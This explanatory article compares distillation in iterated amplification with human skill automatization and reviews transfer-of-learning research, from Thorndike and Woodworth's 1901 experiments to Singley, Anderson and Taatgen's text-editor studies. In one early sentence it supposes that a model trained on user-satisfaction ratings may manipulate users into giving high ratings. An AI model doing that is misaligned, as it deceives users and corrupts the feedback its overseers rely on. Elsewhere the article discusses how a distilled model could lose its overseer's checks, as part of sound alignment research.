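# How Far Automatized Expertise Transfers, and What That Suggests About Distilled AI Models

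## What is distillation in iterated amplification, and why compare it with practised skill?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for any one person to answer or grade. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the final answer directly, a step called distillation. This turns a slow procedure into a quick response, which looks much like what happens when people practise a skill until they no longer have to think it through. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how far learning transfers to tasks the learner did not practise, and many doubt that it transfers far. If the comparison holds, a distilled model's quick answers may also not transfer far beyond the kinds of questions it was trained on.

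### The training cycle

Most machine learning needs a person or program that can score the model's answers. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can tell whether a photograph shows a cat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that neither can score directly, such as choosing between designs for a public transit system. No single person can take in all the relevant facts, and the real results take years to arrive. Developers can use an easier measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model trained hard on it may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. The paper proposes constructing the missing scores from easier judgements.

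Suppose a human is asked which of two transit designs is better. She asks one copy of the model which design would be more useful, another what each would cost, and a third what could go wrong. Each copy works alone. She then weighs their replies, which takes value judgements as well as facts, and gives a verdict. She and the copies together are the amplified overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes this as Amp(M), a human answering a question with access to a model M.

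Developers collect many such questions with their verdicts and train the model to produce the verdict when given the question. The result is the distilled model. The task distribution is the range of training questions and how often each appears. To save the human's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions she would ask and how she would combine the replies, and they use this model in her place to generate the question-verdict pairs.

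Then the cycle starts again with the improved model as the helper. At first the model's replies are random, so the human in effect works alone, and the model learns to answer the simple questions that she can answer unaided. With its help on those, she can manage slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. M₁ imitates Amp(M₀), M₂ imitates Amp(M₁), and so on. The gain in each round can be small, provided that a human with several copies does at least a little better than one copy, but the gains add up quickly. If the human asks two subquestions each time and every distillation is perfect, M₁ does the thinking of one person, M₂ of three (one who asks and two who answer), M₃ of seven, and M₁₀ of 1,023. M₁₀ replies directly, without running through that tree of people.

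Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed to a working case of the same pattern. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, picked each move by a search of 1,600 steps, and its developers trained a network to propose good moves without the search. A Go program can be judged by whether it wins, but a transit plan has no such test, and in amplification the only standard for a good answer is how the human combines the pieces. The 2018 trials of amplification used toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and Christiano and Amodei called their exploration preliminary when they announced the work for the AI company OpenAI.

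### How practised skill becomes fast

A learner usually starts from declarative knowledge, meaning facts and principles she can state, and works through it a piece at a time. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, followed a geometry student who was learning that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed this postulate, the student reread it, repeated it aloud, lost track of what he had already worked out, and checked it off one element at a time. A few problems later he named it "right off the top of my head". Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, explained the change with production rules, which have the form "if this condition holds, then take this action". Practice merges a series of small rules into one large rule and builds in the facts that the person used to retrieve from memory.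 For example, a person dialling a telephone number starts with general rules (find the first digit and dial it, find the next and dial that). After dialling Mary's number often enough, she has a single rule, which is to dial 432-2815 if the goal is to dial Mary's number. Unlike the general rules, this one works only for Mary's number. A skill is automatized once practice has changed it in this way, so that it runs quickly and takes little deliberate attention.

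Other accounts attribute the speed to recognition. A chunk is a familiar pattern stored in long-term memory and recognized as one unit, as a fluent reader takes in a whole word. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* summarizes the theory that strong chess players remember a board after a brief look because they see a few large chunks on it, and that this large advantage does not carry over to shuffled pieces. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, point out that the word "chunk" has different meanings. In Soar, a computer model of the mind, a chunk is a production rule, whereas in ACT-R, a later version of Anderson's theory, it is a unit of declarative knowledge. They also distinguish chunks that people form on purpose, such as a trick for remembering a string of digits, from those that build up unintentionally over long experience,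 which are the kind that chess expertise rests on.

### Near transfer, far transfer and "out of distribution"

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on learning or doing another. Near transfer is between closely related tasks, as when someone who has driven a small car for years can manage a van after a few minutes. Far transfer is between loosely related tasks. If years of crosswords help a person remember what she went to the shop for, that is far transfer. Transfer can also be negative, when old learning interferes with new.

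Whether transfer is near or far is a matter of degree and depends largely on who is judging. University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer* describes far transfer as transfer between contexts that seem remote and alien to one another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, thought this vagueness had kept a century of debate from making progress. They listed nine dimensions along which the settings of learning and use can differ, and concluded that a single figure for the strength of far transfer makes no sense.

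In machine learning, the corresponding question is whether a task is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training questions in kind, size or frequency. For a machine trained to read handwritten postcodes from one country, a letter from a country where people put a bar through the digit 7 is out of distribution in kind. A postcode two digits longer than any in training is out of distribution in size, and a style of handwriting that appeared in one training letter out of a million is out of distribution in frequency. This distinction only partly matches the one between near and far, which describes how two tasks compare in a person's eyes. Because "out of distribution" is defined relative to a particular set of training questions, a change that a person would hardly notice can fall outside that set.

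### The argument by analogy

The comparison between practised skill and distilled models gives an argument in three steps.

1. A person's automatized skill works mainly on cases like those that the person practised.
2. Distillation resembles automatization: in both, a quick, direct response replaces a slow procedure that went step by step.
3. So a distilled model's quick answers may fail on tasks that the amplified overseer never handled.

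To test whether human skill stays close to the practised cases, psychologists teach people one task and then compare them, on another task, with people who never learned the first. They also give experts problems from outside their routine, and pool many training studies to see whether the gains spread. Anderson's example of Mary's telephone number illustrates the claim but does not test it. His theory also allows skill to spread. A child who has one rule for saying "my coat" and another for "my ball" can form a general rule for "my" followed by any object, and Anderson expected people who had studied two text editors to move to a new one more easily than people who had studied only one. General rules also remain after a narrow one is learned, so a person who dials Mary's number without thinking can still dial a stranger's slowly. Specialists disagree about how much skill transfers. *Efficiency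 and Innovation in Transfer* describes some researchers who find transfer very hard to demonstrate and others who see it everywhere once they know where to look. It is therefore safer to claim that skill falls off as tasks grow less like the practised ones, and falls off less after varied practice, than to make the stronger claim that Mary's number suggests.

We can judge whether distillation resembles automatization by comparing the two processes and, at best, by looking inside trained models to see how they reach their answers. The two do have something in common. Anderson describes a person following instructions that include pulling a lever. While she is still working from the instructions, she can stop and ask whether pulling it would do harm in the present circumstances. Once she knows the sequence by heart, she pulls the lever as part of it and skips many of the checks. A distilled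 model could lose the overseer's checks in much the same way, since a question-and-verdict pair doesn't show which checks the human made.

Distillation also differs from practice in important ways. In Anderson's account, learners build the fast rule from their own steps. The distilled model trains only on questions and final answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally reach those answers by some route other than the human's breakdown, perhaps with rules of thumb that take the problem as a whole. If so, findings about people are a poor guide to which questions a model will treat as alike. Hubinger notes that a model might even end up stronger than the overseer it imitates if it finds a compact enough version of what the overseer does. A person also keeps her slow method, or can usually rebuild it, whereas the distilled model on its own has none. Developers can still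 put a strange question to the amplified overseer and wait, but this is only a partial remedy because the overseer gets its subanswers from copies of the same model, which may fail if the subquestions are strange too.

The conclusion about distilled models can be tested directly. Researchers can train a network on one set of questions and try it on others that are larger, rarer or different in kind, using small artificial problems, game-playing programs or language models. The results would hold however well people transfer their skills, but the analogy with people can suggest where to look and raise the odds of finding problems there. There is also a general reason to expect some gap. Hubinger describes the ideal end point of training a model to imitate its overseer as a vast tree of humans consulting one another. A model matches that tree only if it predicts perfectly on all possible inputs,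 which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real training stops well short of this. How much this shortfall matters depends on how far a model extends what it has learned to new questions, and only experiments can settle that.

### Why a gap would spread

In iterated amplification, the distilled model also helps the human in the next round, so a gap in its skill can affect later models as well as its users. Suppose that all the transit questions in training concerned inland cities, and the human now has to compare two transit designs for a port city. She asks a copy of the model what each would cost. It replies as quickly as ever but leaves out tunnelling under the harbour. She asked because she could not estimate the cost herself, so she is badly placed to catch the mistake. A second copy has had the same training and may well repeat it. Her verdict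 then goes into the training data as the correct answer, and the next model learns to give that verdict directly, without a separate question about the harbour.

Small error rates also grow as subanswers are combined. If an answer depends on five subanswers, each right 98 per cent of the time, and any wrong one spoils the result, the combined answer is right only about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, if the errors are independent). In their toy problems, Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each further level of breakdown. They leave it to the system's designer to choose training questions that cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion the overseer will ask.

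## How is transfer of learning measured, and what is the identical-elements theory?

Anyone choosing practice questions for a pupil or an AI model has to judge how much practice on one kind of question will help with another. Until the start of the twentieth century, many educators believed that hard study of almost anything helps with almost everything. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this belief on very simple skills and proposed a much narrower account, the theory of identical elements.

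### Formal discipline

Formal discipline is the doctrine that studying hard subjects strengthens the mind in general. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, traces it to Plato's *Republic*. Its supporters divided the mind into faculties such as observation, attention, memory and reasoning, and thought that improving any part of a faculty improved all of it. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a history of research on transfer, notes that they liked to compare the mind to a muscle. On this view, Latin and geometry are worth studying as mental exercise, even for pupils who will never use either.

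The doctrine can be tested. If people have a single power of observation, training it on one kind of material should improve it on other kinds by roughly as much.

### The experiments of 1901

Thorndike and Woodworth tested people on one task, trained them on another until they had clearly improved at it, and then repeated the first test. They chose similar tasks because they thought it was already obvious that practice in spotting words, for example, does not improve mental arithmetic.

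*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) describes one experiment, on judging areas by eye, in the most detail. Six people estimated the areas of about 125 paper shapes in square centimetres, with a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 sq. cm for reference. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 sq. cm, making one to two thousand guesses and checking the true area after each. Finally they judged the original shapes again, this time without learning the true areas. The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of the error before it, so a figure above 100 means that the person got worse.

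| Person | Rectangles of the practised shape | Other shapes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 61 | 83 |
| J.W. | 111 | 175 |
| W. | about 26 | 118 |
| E.B. | 42 | 75 |

The median error fell to about half its old size on the rectangles but only to about four-fifths on the other shapes. Two people judged the other shapes worse than they had before practice. Only Be. improved more on the other shapes than on the rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to Be. noticing a tendency to guess too low and forming a habit of allowing for it, which works for a circle as well as for a rectangle. Even the rectangles were harder to judge in the retest than in practice. E.B.'s average error was 0.4 sq. cm at the end of practice, when E.B. was told the true area after every guess, and 4.1 sq. cm on the same sizes in the retest.

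They also checked whether skill at judging one size spread to the next size up. One person's typical error was 6.2 sq. cm on rectangles of 41 sq. cm and 3.1 on rectangles of 42. They calculated that four of the six sets of practice guesses had far too many such jumps to be due to chance. They treated the comparisons as independent, although each size appears in two of them, so they probably overstated the odds against chance somewhat.

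With other materials the results varied greatly from person to person. Thorndike and Woodworth report that W. and T. both practised on rectangles of up to 12 square inches and cut their errors to 28 and 39 per cent of the starting level. On triangles, T.'s error then fell to 43 per cent of its starting level, while W.'s rose to 230 per cent. Both also practised on lines between half an inch and an inch and a half long, and cut their errors to about a quarter. On lines of 6 to 12 inches, W.'s total error then rose from 7.5 inches to 11, while T.'s was still 7.5. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes the work on areas as showing no transfer from rectangles to triangles, which is too strong. Some people improved a good deal and others not at all, and this unevenness is hard to explain by formal discipline, since everyone had the same kind of training.

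In the last set of experiments, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Thorndike and Woodworth found that the time per page fell by 38 per cent and that the number of missed words halved. The same people took nine other marking tests before and after, with different pairs of letters, misspelled words or capital As. Their total time on these fell by 17 per cent. Eight people who had no practice took three of the tests twice and were about 9 per cent faster the second time, though they missed more words, so part of the 17 per cent gain did not come from the training.

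Accuracy improved most on tests that shared both a letter and a page layout with the practice. On pages laid out like the practice pages, the share of words that people caught rose by 19 per cent for words containing *s* and *p* and 13 per cent for *e* and *r*, pairs that include a practised letter. It rose by 8 per cent for *i* and *t* and 7 per cent for *c* and *a*, which include no practised letter. On pages with different type and line length, it fell by 18 per cent for *a* and *n* and 11 per cent for *l* and *o*. People had also sped up most on those last two tests, so they may just have been hurrying. Thorndike and Woodworth admitted they had no way to weigh time saved against accuracy lost.

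These experiments were small and rough. Each of the main ones had at most five or six people, and the work on areas had no untrained comparison group. Thorndike and Woodworth warned readers not to take individual records too seriously. Without a comparison group, the area experiments probably overstate transfer, since people often do better on a second test even without training. The results are good evidence against a general power that improves evenly whatever it is trained on, but they are much too noisy to show how quickly transfer falls off as tasks become less alike.

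### The theory of identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". According to the theory of identical elements, practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. For example, Thorndike later wrote that addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition, and that Latin helps with French because many of the facts a pupil learns for one are needed for the other.

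In its simplest form the theory can be written as a fraction:

expected transfer from A to B = elements that A and B share ÷ elements in B

Suppose skill A has 10 elements, skill B has 20, and they share 5. If every element takes equally long to learn, someone who knows A has done 5/20, or 25 per cent, of the work of learning B. Someone who knows B has done 5/10, or 50 per cent, of the work of learning A. Transfer can therefore be larger in one direction than the other, even though the overlap is the same.

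The hard part is saying what counts as an element. Thorndike and Woodworth's own examples are varied and include a mental picture of how big 49 sq. cm is, the habit one subject, Be., had of correcting low guesses, a pattern of eye movements, the letter *s* and the width of a column of print. According to *Transfer*, a chapter on training from the National Academies, the US advisory body, later readers usually took the theory to be about links between a stimulus and a response, although there are signs that Thorndike meant something mental. Charles Judd argued in 1908 that boys had carried over a principle rather than identical elements, but his result counted against the theory only if a principle cannot itself be an element.

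### First attempts and savings

The fraction above measures the work saved in learning B. Thorndike and Woodworth instead measured how well people did on a single test of B after training on A. They acknowledged that training on A might not improve someone's ability at B but still help them improve at it faster.

Researchers can measure transfer in either way. A first-attempt measure compares how well people do on B the first time they try it, with and without having learned A. A savings measure compares how much time or practice they need to reach a set standard on B:

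savings (%) = 100 × (time to learn B from scratch − time to learn B after A) ÷ time to learn B from scratch

If learning task B takes 10 hours from scratch and 6 hours after learning task A, the savings are 100 × (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40 per cent. If B takes 12 hours after A, the savings are −20 per cent, which is negative transfer. The formula leaves out the time spent learning A. Someone who spends 8 hours on A to save 4 hours on B spends 4 more hours in total, which is worthwhile only if A is worth learning for its own sake.

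The two measures can give different results. A pianist's first attempt at the violin may sound as bad as any other beginner's, so a first-attempt measure shows no transfer. But she can already read music and keep time, so she may reach a given standard in 6 months where a complete beginner needs 10. Conversely, a squash player may beat other beginners in her first game of tennis but take as long as they do to become good, because she has to unlearn her squash stroke.

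People can fail at a first attempt because they lack something they could learn in minutes. One of Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects, N., knew the length of an inch in centimetres but otherwise had no idea how big a square centimetre was. Her average error in estimating the areas of four small shapes was 22.7 sq. cm. After she looked at four sample areas for two minutes, it fell to 8.8, and 28 rounds of practice on rectangles then reduced it only to 6.0. Testing only N.'s first attempt would have badly underestimated how close she was to being able to do the task.

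Most published scores for AI models are first-attempt measures. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions and count the right answers, without training it further. To measure savings, they would have to train it on the new task and count how many examples it needs to reach a set score, compared with a model that lacks the earlier training. The distilled model that overlooked the harbour tunnel might need a hundred more examples to correct the error, or a million, and its first score gives little indication which. In iterated amplification, only the first attempt counts while the human is combining subanswers. Savings determine how much more training developers will need to close the gap in a later round.

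### The circularity objection

Suppose researchers find that learning A halves the time people need to learn B, and conclude that A and B share half their elements. If A had saved no time, they would have concluded that the two share none. Used this way, the theory fits every possible result, so it predicts nothing. The National Academies chapter calls this reasoning obviously circular, and adds that specifying the elements in advance is harder than it looks.

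Thorndike and Woodworth were vulnerable to the objection. They suggested that people might have become faster at marking words of all kinds because the tasks shared habits of eye movement, but they had not listed eye movements as an element beforehand or recorded any. They called their experiments rough and hoped that others would find the exact elements that training changes.

Judging by eye how alike two tasks are is not enough to predict transfer. In one experiment that the National Academies chapter describes, Logan and Klapp had people check sums such as A + 2 = D by counting forward through the alphabet. At first each extra step in the count added 486 milliseconds to the response time, but after 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each it added only 45. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, people were almost as slow as when they had begun, although the task was the same.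 In another experiment, MacKay asked people who spoke both English and German to repeat a sentence 12 times as fast as they could and then say it in the other language. They said the translation just as fast as the last repetition, although it required quite different mouth movements.

Both results can be explained. With enough practice, people seem to remember the answer to each particular sum, and those memories don't help with new letters. The two versions of MacKay's sentence share a meaning, which was new to the speakers, while pronouncing either language was already well practised. An explanation devised after the result needs a further test. MacKay's account provides one, because it implies that transfer should be imperfect where the parts that differ are not yet well practised, as when people write with the hand they don't normally use.

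A version of the theory that avoids the circle needs several things before anyone measures transfer:

- A list of the elements in each task, drawn up from how people do the task.
- A rule for when two elements count as the same. Most people would call 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same fact, but Taatgen cites studies by Rickard and colleagues which suggest that people store them separately.
- An estimate of how well learners already know each shared element. Further practice on simple sums does little for long addition, according to work by Frensch and Geary that Taatgen also cites, perhaps because adults can hardly get better at simple sums.
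- A formula that turns the overlap into an amount of transfer, such as the fraction above.

With these in place, the theory predicts that a 10-hour task with a 25 per cent overlap will take about 7.5 hours, and a result of 4 or 10 hours would count against it. In the 1980s, Mark Singley and John Anderson used production rules as the elements.

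## Can shared rules predict how much one skill helps another?

Singley and Anderson wrote out each skill as a list of production rules, or "productions", and used the number of rules two skills shared to predict how much one would help a person learn the other. This is the theory of identical productions. Experiments on text editing suggest that it ranks pairs of tasks well but predicts too little transfer. Later work suggests this is because people also carry over facts and principles, and may reuse parts of a rule even when the whole rule is different.

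### Counting the rules

To apply the theory, researchers work out the steps people take in each task and write a rule for each step. For example, users of two invented text editors, Quill and Slate, have to read the next correction marked on a printed page, get to the right line on the computer and change the text. One rule for both editors might be "if the goal is to make the next correction and you have not read it yet, look at the page and read it". The rules for getting to the right line differ, because Quill users type a line number and Slate users press an arrow key. The counts in this table are made up for illustration.

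| Part of the task | Rules in Quill | Rules in Slate | Rules in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the correction and deciding what to do | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Getting to the right line | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Changing the text | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 18 |

A Quill user who moves to Slate already knows 18 of Slate's 30 rules, so the theory predicts that she will learn it in 60 per cent less time than a beginner. If a beginner needs 10 hours, the Quill user should need 4. A Slate user who moves to Quill already knows 18 of Quill's 40 rules and should save 45 per cent.

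This calculation treats all rules as equally important, but Singley and Anderson also allowed for how often people use each one. Suppose a former Quill user has to press Slate's arrow key repeatedly to reach the right line, so she applies each of the six rules for getting there three times per correction and every other rule once. Each correction then takes 42 rule uses (12 + 18 + 12), and she already knows the rules for only 18 of them. The prediction drops from 60 to 43 per cent because the rules she repeats are all new to her.

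Researchers can avoid the circularity objection by settling the list of rules before they see how much people transfer, but they still have to use judgement. Suppose users delete a line by pressing K in Quill and D in Slate. A researcher could treat these as two rules or as one rule with a different key filled in, and the choice changes the number of shared rules. Taatgen points out that it is not completely clear which the theory requires.

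### The text-editor experiment

Singley and Anderson (1985), in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, tested the idea on secretarial school students who had never used a computer. The students could already type well, so most of what they had to learn was how to use the editors.

They used three real text editors. ED and EDT were line editors, an older type of program that shows one line at a time. The user types commands to move to another line or change the current one. In ED, for example, "s/is/was/p" replaces "is" with "was". Emacs is a screen editor, which shows a page of text and lets the user move a cursor around it. Five groups used the editors in different orders. Everyone worked three hours a day for six days.

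| Days 1 and 2 | Days 3 and 4 | Days 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs | Emacs | Emacs |
| ED | ED | Emacs |
| EDT | EDT | Emacs |
| ED | EDT | Emacs |
| EDT | ED | Emacs |

A sixth group served as a typing control. Each day began with instructions or a refresher for that day's editor, covering only the commands participants would need. Participants then worked through printed 18-line pages, each marked with six corrections. Each correction meant inserting, deleting or replacing a character, word, string of characters or whole line.

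Singley and Anderson found that skill carried over from one line editor to the other and from the line editors to Emacs. People who had used another editor did better on all four measures. They took less time in total, pressed fewer keys, left fewer errors in the text and spent less time on each keystroke. The fewer keystrokes suggest that they chose more efficient ways of making a change, and the shorter time per keystroke suggests that they stopped to think less often.

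Transfer between the two line editors was nearly complete. On their first day with ED, beginners took 115 seconds per correction. People who had already spent two days on EDT took 46 seconds on their first day with ED, which was the third day of the experiment. People who had used ED from the start took 44 seconds on that same day. Singley and Anderson scored transfer as a share of the improvement that practice on the new editor itself would have brought:

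transfer (%) = 100 × (beginners' time − switchers' time) ÷ (beginners' time − stayers' time)

For ED this gives 100 × (115 − 46) ÷ (115 − 44), or 97 per cent. This score differs from savings, which compare the time people need to reach a set standard. A score of 100 per cent means that two days on the other editor helped as much as two days on this one, though people could still have more to learn. The small gap between the two groups had disappeared by the fourth day.

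To explain the results, Singley and Anderson proposed a model in which editing has a general component, shared by all editors, and a specific component, unique to each editor. Practice on any editor improves the general component, but only practice on a particular editor improves its specific component. Suppose a beginner takes 100 seconds per correction, 70 for general work such as reading the marks and 30 for work specific to the editor, and two days of practice cut these to 25 and 15. Someone who then switches to a similar editor takes 25 + 30 = 55 seconds, and someone who stays takes 25 + 15 = 40. The switcher keeps 45 of the 60 seconds saved by practice, so the transfer score is 75 per cent.

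### How well the count predicted transfer

Singley and Anderson then compared the measured transfer with the number of shared rules. They divided each correction into two stages, moving to the right line and changing it, and divided each stage into planning and execution. Execution time ran from the first keystroke to the last, excluding pauses longer than two seconds, and the rest counted as planning. Most of the learning took place in planning, so they made the comparison there. They took the rules from Card, Moran and Newell's 1983 analysis of text editing.

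| Planning stage | Switch | Measured transfer (%) | Predicted from shared rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the line | ED to EDT | 87 | 68 |
| Moving to the line | EDT to ED | 91 | 75 |
| Moving to the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61 | 39 |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105 | 90 |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99 | 85 |
| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62 | 27 |

The predictions get the order almost entirely right. They put switches between line editors well above switches to Emacs, and for the line editors they put changing a line above moving to one. The two measured figures for Emacs are practically equal, so the order of those two predictions matters little. (The score of 105 means that people who switched to EDT planned slightly faster than those who had used it all along, which is probably chance.)

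All six predictions were too low, by 14 to 35 points. The largest errors were for Emacs, where the shared rules accounted for only about half of the transfer. Fewer shared rules did mean less transfer, but someone using the theory to decide whether to learn a line editor first would have seriously underestimated the benefit.

The experiment also has two minor weaknesses, which Taatgen mentions and thinks are unlikely to be critical. Sessions lasted three hours whichever editor people used, so those with a slow editor made fewer corrections. The researchers measured transfer between line editors on day 3 but transfer to Emacs on day 5, and transfer may change with the amount of earlier practice.

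Other researchers had more success with similar models. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) compared two full-screen editors that differed only in the word order of their commands. In one, the user named the action before the object ("delete", then "word"), and in the other the object came first. A production-rule model successfully predicted how long training would take. The same kind of model accounts for large transfer between line editors, from line editors to screen editors, and between text and graphics editors. These are all cases of near transfer, where people would expect one program to help with another even without a formal model.

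### Rules that work in only one direction

Two tasks can draw on the same fact and still share no rules because of how people acquire rules.

Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, followed a student, BR, who was learning the programming language LISP. LISP's built-in function CAR returns the first element of a list, and BR's exercise was to define a new function, FIRST, that does the same thing. She had a template for writing definitions and an example that converted Fahrenheit to centigrade, and she copied their structure a piece at a time. She mistakenly put brackets around the last item because the example had brackets there. More than half of the students who tried the exercise on Anderson's computer tutor made the same mistake.

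Anderson's simulation of BR solved the problem as BR did, then merged the steps into two new rules. One writes the opening of any definition of this kind, and the other fills in the input to a function by writing the variable's name. Both BR and the simulation were much faster on the next exercise, a function called SECOND. Students on the tutor made a median of two errors in the opening on FIRST and none on SECOND, and their median time fell from 237 seconds to 96. For the input, median errors fell from three to none and median time from 96 seconds to 26. The students improved on the parts that the new rules covered, but they always wrote FIRST before SECOND, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tutor.

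Anderson argued that each of these rules is specific to one use of the knowledge as well as to one subject. BR already had a rule for writing programs: if the goal is to get the first element of a list, write CAR and then the list. To work out what someone else's program does, she would need a different rule: if the program has CAR followed by a list, take the list's first element. Both rules rely on the same fact about CAR, but their conditions and actions differ. The two skills therefore share no rules, and the theory predicts that practice at writing programs will not improve the skill of working out what they do.

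McKendree and Anderson (1987) tested this prediction with LISP. Practice at evaluating expressions, or working out the result a piece of code gives, helped people little in writing code. Anderson and Fincham (1994) found a similar pattern outside programming. People learned from examples how the times of two events were related, such as the second always falling two days after the first, and practised working out one time from the other. They became faster in the practised direction than in the reverse, and the difference grew with practice.

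This growing difference fits Anderson, Fincham and Douglass's (1997) account of how rules develop. At first a learner takes a worked example, from a book or memory, and maps its solution onto the new problem. With repeated practice she develops general rules and stops consulting the example. Unlike an example, which can be read in either direction, a rule runs only from its condition to its action. As she relies more on the rule, she may get faster in the practised direction without getting much faster in the other.

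Iterated amplification also trains in one direction. In the transit example, the model learns to judge which of two designs is better. If its skill were as specific as these rules, it could become good at this and remain poor at proposing a design, even though both tasks draw on the same facts about cities. Developers would then have to train or test the model on each use they care about. However, the evidence that people's skill is this specific is mixed.

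Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm (1995) also studied evaluating and writing LISP code and found more transfer between the two than shared rules predict. Their result counts against the claim that practicing one use of knowledge teaches people only rules for that use. It is less damaging to the broader theory, because Singley and Anderson had already found that people carry over more than rules.

### Facts and principles carry over more widely

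*The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (Singley and Anderson, 1989) covers calculus as well as text editing. Shared rules explained some of the transfer in calculus. The rest made sense only if students also carried over declarative knowledge, the facts and principles from which they had first built their rules. For example, a student who knows that a derivative is a rate of change can apply this to a leaking tank or a firm's costs, even if she has practised only one of these problems. She will probably be slow at the unfamiliar one because she has to work out how the principle applies.

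Studies of people learning a second programming language show the difference between the two kinds of transfer most clearly. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) summarizes five years of this work on LISP, Prolog and Pascal. Learning to write code in one language did little or nothing to reduce the time people took or the errors they made when writing code in another. The theory predicts this, because the rules for writing code in the three languages are completely different.

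People did benefit when they read about the new language. In one study, students who took the first Prolog lesson before the first LISP lesson coded no faster than people without Prolog, but they read the LISP textbook and the tutor's messages much faster. They gained only on passages about concepts the two languages share, such as variables and lists. Anderson's group later found the same pattern in a large course, in both directions and in every lesson.

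This result avoids the circularity objection because the researchers could predict which passages people would read faster and then check whether the gain appeared only in those passages.

Skilled programmers showed a similar split in another study that Anderson describes. Each knew two languages and solved a problem in one and then the other. They spent less time planning the second program but no less time writing the code. They also tended to keep the method that suited the first language. After solving a problem in Prolog, for example, they often used the same method in LISP, where a different one would have worked better. They even reused variable names.

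Anderson describes a trade-off between production rules, which support fast performance but transfer little, and declarative knowledge, which transfers widely but supports slower performance. He also came to see rules as more specific than he had thought. He had expected students to extract the essence of a program, which they could then express in any language, but they seemed to be translating from one notation to another, with their understanding attached to the notation. He concluded that his theory had moved back some way towards Thorndike's narrower one.

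The trade-off probably explains the extra transfer that Pennington and her colleagues found. Practice at evaluating code may strengthen people's knowledge of what each function does, as well as teach them rules for evaluating it. They can then use that knowledge to write code. The trade-off also suggests why studies of practice in one direction can disagree. Transfer will depend on how well people still remember what the functions do, how much time they have to apply that knowledge, and whether they have practised for so long that they rely on rules alone.

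### Breaking rules into smaller elements

Taatgen proposed a different solution, which is to compare the parts of production rules, because he thinks a whole rule is too large to be the basic element of skill. In his models of the three editors, the Emacs rule for deleting a line checks that the next correction is a deletion and that the user is at the stage of deciding what to do, then presses control-K and records that the next stage has begun. The ED rule does the same except that the user types a full stop and "d". If researchers compare whole rules, they may count these two as different even though most of their parts are the same.

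In his theory, the smallest elements of skill either compare two pieces of information, for example to check whether they are the same, or copy a piece of information from one mental location to another, such as from sight to memory. His model has nearly 1,700 of these elements. They carry no content, so the same element copies a letter, a number or a word from sight to memory. The content, such as which key to press, comes from instructions the person has memorized.

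Practice combines elements that often occur one after another into larger units, usually adding the task-specific content last. Before a learner has a rule for deleting a line in Emacs, she has a unit that does everything except supply the key. When she moves to ED, she can use this unit immediately and has only one combining step left, while a complete beginner has many.

Taatgen shows how this could work between tasks that look nothing alike. In one, a person counts from 2 to 5. In the other, she answers the question "Is a canary an animal?" by recalling that a canary is a bird and that a bird is an animal. In both, she holds the current item in mind, recalls what comes next, and checks whether she has reached the end. A simulated learner who has practised counting has therefore already learned several of the units the canary task needs. Under the older way of counting shared rules, the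 two tasks would have none in common, since one set of rules mentions numbers and the other mentions categories.

He tested the theory by running simulated learners through Singley and Anderson's six-day experiment. For planning the move to the right line, the simulation predicted transfer of 81 per cent from ED to EDT, 90 per cent from EDT to ED and 66 per cent from a line editor to Emacs. For planning the change, it predicted 90, 92 and 57 per cent, in the same order. These predictions differ from the measured figures by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the predictions from shared rules. The improvement is greatest for Emacs, where few whole rules match but many parts of rules do.

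The simulation assumes that learners remember their instructions perfectly, so it starts out faster than real people, and it includes only half of the types of correction. When Taatgen trained it on ED for one to four blocks of 240 corrections before switching editors, the percentage of transfer fell as the amount of training increased. In the simulation, early practice builds general units that other editors can use, while later practice builds rules that only ED can use.

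Taatgen also modelled an arithmetic experiment by Elio (1986). People memorized a set of formulas for rating the pollution in a water sample and practised them on 50 problems. Some steps used numbers on the screen, and others combined the results of earlier steps. Everyone then solved 50 more problems with a new procedure. The new procedure kept the steps that used numbers on the screen for one group, kept the way of combining results for another, and changed both for a control group. People were fastest on steps they had already practised, but even the control group benefited from its earlier training. Taatgen's model reproduces both effects because practised steps carry over whole, while general units for calculating and keeping track of results help with all the steps.

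### How the theory explains some far transfer

Because the elements have no content, the theory allows transfer between tasks that share only a pattern of steps. Researchers dispute how often this happens. Taatgen's main examples come from experiments on training mental control, but other studies of such training have found no transfer.

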